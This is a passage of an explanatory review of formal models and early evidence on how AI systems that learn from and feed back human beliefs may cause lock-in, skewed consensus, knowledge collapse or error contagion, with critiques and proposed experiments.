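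Above the threshold, later observations never correct early errors, because new observations arrive at a steady rate while the echoes of old ones multiply. With trust levels of 0.11, observations from the first round end up with about 21% more weight than those from the third, which in turn have about 21% more than those from the fifth. By the hundredth round, a new observation has almost no effect. Users also become increasingly confident because they mistake each echo for new evidence.

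### How wrong would the locked-in belief be?

The theorem shows that the final belief will be wrong, but not by how much. In this example the error would be small. If only the users make observations, the model's equations imply that their final belief is about as accurate as a plain average of everyone's observations from 21 rounds. Even if everyone fully trusts everyone else's stated precision, the final belief is about as accurate as an average from two rounds, or 200 observations for 100 users.

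Lock-in is therefore most dangerous when early information is worse than later information, as it might be in the first weeks of an epidemic. The model leaves this case out because it assumes that observations are equally good in every round and that people's errors are unrelated.

The threshold also depends on how the AI weighs a large number of users. With a million users, trust levels of just over 0.001 would be enough for lock-in, because the AI adds up everyone's confidence. If the AI instead divided its trust among the users, setting λ1 to 1/(N − 1), the product would equal λ2. Lock-in would then occur only if users treated the AI's beliefs as more precise than the AI stated. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each person tends to fall as groups grow. They also mention forces that the model omits, such as fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human beliefs.

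The result also holds when trust varies between users and changes slowly, as long as total trust stays above the threshold by a fixed margin. It doesn't cover users who lose trust in the AI when they catch an error.

### Simulated users and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had a small LLM, GPT-4.1 Nano, play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority", played by the same LLM, which had read opinions from the group. Each simulated person then restated their opinion, and another LLM placed it on a scale from 0 to 1.

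On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale, at around 0.1 or 0.9. The group began split into two opposing camps over whether the late Supreme Court judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had betrayed her ideals by not retiring, but after 200 rounds nearly everyone was at around 0.9.

The instructions may have caused part of this. They described the authority as having expertise, required the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance, and ruled out the answer that the issue is complex. The simulation also never gave anyone new evidence, so it shows opinions converging but can't show that people had stopped responding to evidence. Qiu and colleagues say they would like to add new evidence in future simulations.

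For a test with real people, they used WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations that Cheng and colleagues searched for oracle requests. It contains about 838,000 conversations with 167,000 users over roughly a year. An LLM listed the concepts in each conversation, and the main analysis kept the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion. They then measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were.

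If the loop narrows people's ideas, this variety should fall over time. It fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and both trends were statistically significant. When the researchers counted all concepts, not only those about values, variety fell with both models. They suggest that some of the increases may come from users discovering more things a chatbot can do.

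The evidence is stronger for what happened when a new version of a model replaced an old one. The trend in variety turned downwards at all three version changes with enough data. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden change in the trend when a new version arrived suggests that the version contributed. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users, adjusting for factors such as language and conversation length. The estimated effect of new versions was negative on all six measures of variety, but statistically significant on only two. The main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

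Even if new versions did reduce variety, that would be weak evidence of lock-in. A new version is better at some tasks than the old one, so people may bring it different tasks. A narrower range of topics also doesn't mean people agree more, since a thousand users arguing about abortion from every side would score low on variety. Qiu and colleagues call the results early-stage evidence and say they don't know why variety fell.

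### When some people count for more in the training data

People can end up with distorted beliefs even if nobody becomes overconfident. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. Each person begins with one piece of information about an unknown number, then repeatedly replaces their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs of the people they listen to. If everyone can influence everyone else, directly or through others, they normally all reach the same belief. The ideal result is the plain average of the initial information, since each person's information is equally reliable.

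The authors add an AI aggregator, an AI that learns from people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. After the first round, the AI and the people update like this:

AI's new output = ρ × its last output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of people's beliefs

person's new belief = (1 − β) × average of the beliefs she listens to + β × AI's last output

The training weights in the AI's average measure how strongly each person's views feature in its data. The persistence, ρ, is low if the AI retrains quickly on current beliefs and high if it changes slowly. The reliance, β, is the weight a person gives the AI.

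Suppose there are only two people, whose initial information is 10 and 0, and each gives the other's belief the same weight as her own. Without an AI, they would agree on the ideal answer, 5, after one round. Now add an AI with training weights of 0.8 for the first person and 0.2 for the second, perhaps because the first posts more online. Its first output is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. With a reliance of 0.3 and a persistence of 0.7, beliefs change as follows:

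| Round | Both people's belief | AI's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 8.00 |
| 2 | 5.90 | 7.10 |
| 3 | 6.26 | 6.74 |
| Eventually | 6.50 | 6.50 |

They settle at 6.5 instead of 5, so the first person's information has 65% of the influence on the result instead of 50%. The over-representation of the first person's posts in the training data has shifted both people's beliefs, including the first person's own. Each gave the AI less than a third of the weight in every round, but the small shifts accumulated because they kept consulting it.

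### How fast to retrain, and on whose beliefs

The paper's main result is about the speed of retraining, and the two-person case does not show it. Faster retraining helps in that case because the two people would pool their information perfectly without the AI, so the sooner the influence of its skewed first output fades, the better. The consensus would be 5.75 with a persistence of 0.1 (faster retraining) and 7.25 with a persistence of 0.9.

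Acemoglu and colleagues model a majority and a minority who mostly listen to their own group. If the majority is twice as large as the minority, and people are ten times as likely to have a link with someone in their own group as with someone in the other, the majority's information has 78% of the influence without any AI, although the majority is only 67% of the population. A developer could correct this by giving the minority more weight when training an AI. The researchers prove that suitable weights always exist if the developer knows how segregated the groups are and how much each relies on the AI.

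Developers seldom know these things, so the paper examines whether any training weights improve on having no AI across a whole range of segregation and at every level of reliance. Some do if the AI retrains slowly enough, but practically none do if it retrains faster than a certain threshold. This threshold is proved to be a persistence of at least 0.5, so practically no weights meet this standard when the AI gives its own past output less than half the weight in each update. An AI that retrains quickly closely tracks current beliefs, in which the majority already has too much influence, and feeds that imbalance back to everyone.

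This is a demanding standard. When the majority is twice the size of the minority, the proof covers ranges of segregation that start somewhere above 4 (where 4 means people are four times as likely to have links within their group as outside it) and extend beyond 40. The authors chose these bounds to simplify the proof and say the bounds aren't strictly necessary. But a developer who could estimate segregation even roughly might find training weights that help, however fast the AI retrains.

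Favouring the minority does not reliably help either. When both groups rely on the AI to the same small extent, giving the minority more than half of the training weight helps only at moderate levels of segregation. It overcorrects at low levels, and at high levels it also makes the consensus worse because the groups have too little contact to offset the AI's bias.

The paper also compares one global AI with several local ones. Suppose a fishing community has first-hand knowledge of the sea and a farming community has first-hand knowledge of the soil. Each community has an AI that trains only on its own members' beliefs about its own subject, and its members rely on that AI more than outsiders do. These local AIs improve beliefs about both subjects compared with having no AI. If a global AI replaces them, beliefs about at least one subject become worse than with the local AIs.

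This result depends largely on the model's assumptions. The global AI cannot vary a community's training weight by subject, so giving the fishermen more weight on the sea also gives them more weight on the soil. People with no knowledge of a subject also start with a belief of zero, which others average in as if it were information. A real LLM might learn to rely on farmers about soil and fishermen about the sea, which would avoid much of the problem.

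### Good advice and the loss of shared knowledge

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* and the aggregator model, people would do better if they understood where the AI's output came from. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a problem that would remain even if everyone understood the AI perfectly and it gave good advice.

A good decision in their model needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and specific knowledge, such as this patient's symptoms. Specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. In the simplest version, a person's expected payoff is

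chance that the general part is right × chance that the specific part is right − cost of effort

A person's effort improves the specific part of her decision and adds a little to shared general knowledge, as when a doctor who works through a difficult case discusses it with colleagues. She doesn't consider this benefit to others when she decides how hard to work. General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes, so people have to keep replenishing it.

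Now suppose an AI advises her about the specific part, which raises her chance of getting it right with no effort from 68% to 95%. By the paper's formula, the benefit of a little extra effort falls by about 89%, so she sensibly puts in less effort. If everyone does the same, shared general knowledge shrinks. This reduces the benefit of effort further, because specific knowledge is worth less to people who lack general knowledge.

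Acemoglu and colleagues show that shared knowledge can eventually vanish if two conditions hold:

- **Effort is very elastic.** People must cut their effort sharply when its reward falls. The paper's formulas imply that when shared knowledge is close to zero, a 1% fall in the reward has to reduce effort by more than 4%. If effort is less elastic than this, more accurate AI still reduces shared knowledge but can't eliminate it.
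- **The AI's advice is accurate enough.** With elastic effort and less accurate advice, a society may keep a large stock of shared knowledge if it starts with enough. As accuracy improves, it needs a larger initial stock. Beyond a certain accuracy, knowledge collapses whatever the starting point.

Total welfare in the model generally rises with the AI's accuracy and then falls, so the AI that is best for society is less accurate than the most accurate one possible. The authors discuss policies that deliberately make the AI's advice less precise. A summary by the MIT Stone Center describes a temporary moratorium on such AI to rebuild shared knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on accuracy. Better ways to pool what people know always raise welfare in the model, and they don't require making the AI less accurate.

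### Objections to the collapse model

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, accept that individuals ignore how the knowledge they create benefits others, but doubt that collapse will follow. Their most important objection is that nobody has measured how elastic effort is, meaning how much it falls as AI improves. Doctors and engineers have licences and reputations to protect and face legal liability, so they may keep working hard however good the AI is, while people in other fields may not. An average for the whole economy would hide these differences.

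They also object that AI can produce general knowledge itself. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structures of proteins, has added a great deal to what all biologists know, and an AI that helps a developer turn a quick fix into public documentation makes each hour of her work more useful to others. The original paper partly answers this with an extension where AI generates some general knowledge. The collapsed state then retains some shared knowledge, but the main results still hold as long as AI is not a perfect substitute for human effort, and it is an open question whether that will remain true.

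Kallel and El Louadi raise three further objections:

- The model fixes the kinds of knowledge in advance, so it can't represent new skills that people develop by working with AI.
- Earlier warnings of cognitive decline, about writing and printing for example, turned out to be exaggerated. As they concede, AI may be different because it can replace the reasoning itself and not just store or spread the results.
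- No company wants to make its product less accurate, and countries that compete over AI are unlikely to agree on a cap.

The last objection is about the proposed remedy, so it is no reason to think collapse is unlikely. Robbins adds in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model's generations are identical and never overlap, and argues that a more realistic population would change the model's results on stability.

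The best evidence for the model comes from Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer one another's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024), which found that questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms in the six months after ChatGPT's release. This fits the prediction that people contribute less to shared knowledge when an AI can solve their immediate problem. But some of the discussion may have moved to places researchers can't see, such as company wikis. Many of the missing questions may also have had answers on the site already, so we can't tell from the count how many would have led to new knowledge.

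Kallel and El Louadi suggest another test, which is to check whether AI advice itself gets worse in fields where people rely on it heavily. This would be a better test of their simplified version of the model than of the original. In the original, the AI's advice stays equally accurate and becomes useless only because people no longer have the general knowledge they need to benefit from it.

### Errors that people pass on

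Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, ask when an AI's errors will grow as people repeat them and the AI retrains on the result. They track two quantities, the average error in people's beliefs and the error in the AI's output. Errors eventually die out if

(1 − δ) × [(1 − μ) × α + μ × (1 − κ)] < 1

Here δ is the share of error that people correct or forget in each round, μ is the share of their information that comes from AI, and κ is the share of the AI's error that a regulator or company filters out. The network's amplification, α, is above 1 if errors grow as people share them, for instance because a platform promotes sensational posts.

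Suppose people correct 10% of errors in each round, get 30% of their information from AI, and amplify errors by a factor of 1.2. Without filtering, errors grow by up to about 2.6% per round, since 0.9 × (0.7 × 1.2 + 0.3) = 1.026. Filtering out 10% of the AI's error is just enough to stop the growth.

In this model, the danger comes from how people and platforms spread information, although the paper emphasizes AI as the source. The AI learns from people's average error and doesn't magnify it. Under the condition, if the network doesn't amplify errors (α is at most 1), they always die out, however much people use AI. If the network does amplify them, greater use of AI makes the system more stable. In the example, if people got 60% of their information from AI, the left side of the condition would fall to 0.972 and errors would die out without any filtering.

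The equations are also approximations that hold only when beliefs are close to the truth, so they can show whether small errors will start to grow, but not how far a society would eventually drift.

### What the models predict, and what anyone has tested

| Model | Cause of the harm | Main prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-in | Users mistake their own views, repeated by the AI, for new evidence | With enough mutual trust, beliefs stop responding to evidence | Simulated opinions converged. In real conversations, topics narrowed after version changes, but varied more over time with one model |
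| AI aggregator | Some people count for too much in the training data | Consensus shifts, and fast retraining leaves no setting that is safe in all conditions | No experiments yet |
| Knowledge collapse | Good advice reduces the effort that creates shared knowledge | Very accurate AI can destroy shared knowledge if effort is elastic | Fewer public questions on Stack Overflow. Nobody has measured the elasticity |
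| Network contagion | People amplify errors, and the AI retrains on them | Small errors grow unless people correct them or someone filters the AI's output | No direct test |

The models imply different advice for developers. A more accurate AI helps in the contagion model, where filtering out its errors makes beliefs more stable, but it can do harm in the collapse model. Slower retraining gives developers more room for error in the aggregator model. In the contagion model, it affects only how fast errors grow, not whether they grow, because the condition for stability does not depend on retraining speed.

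These models can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they describe different processes that could occur together. For example, a hospital's AI might reduce the effort that doctors put into difficult cases and also over-represent the views of doctors who write the most notes. But the disagreements make it risky to base a policy on any one model.

Qiu and colleagues looked for falling diversity of opinion. In DeGroot's model, people reach a consensus with or without an AI, so convergence alone is weak evidence of the AI's influence and can't show which model is right. The aggregator model predicts that people will settle on a different consensus, and researchers can test that only if they know what information people started with.

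Researchers could arrange this in an experiment. The members of each group would receive private hints about a quantity the researchers know, such as the number of beans in a jar, and then discuss it with the help of an AI that summarises their estimates. By varying the weight the AI gives each person, the researchers could test whether the group's answer moves as much as the aggregator model predicts. They could then hand out better hints to test whether the group still responds to evidence, which existing tests of lock-in have not shown. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest experiments on training weights as future work.
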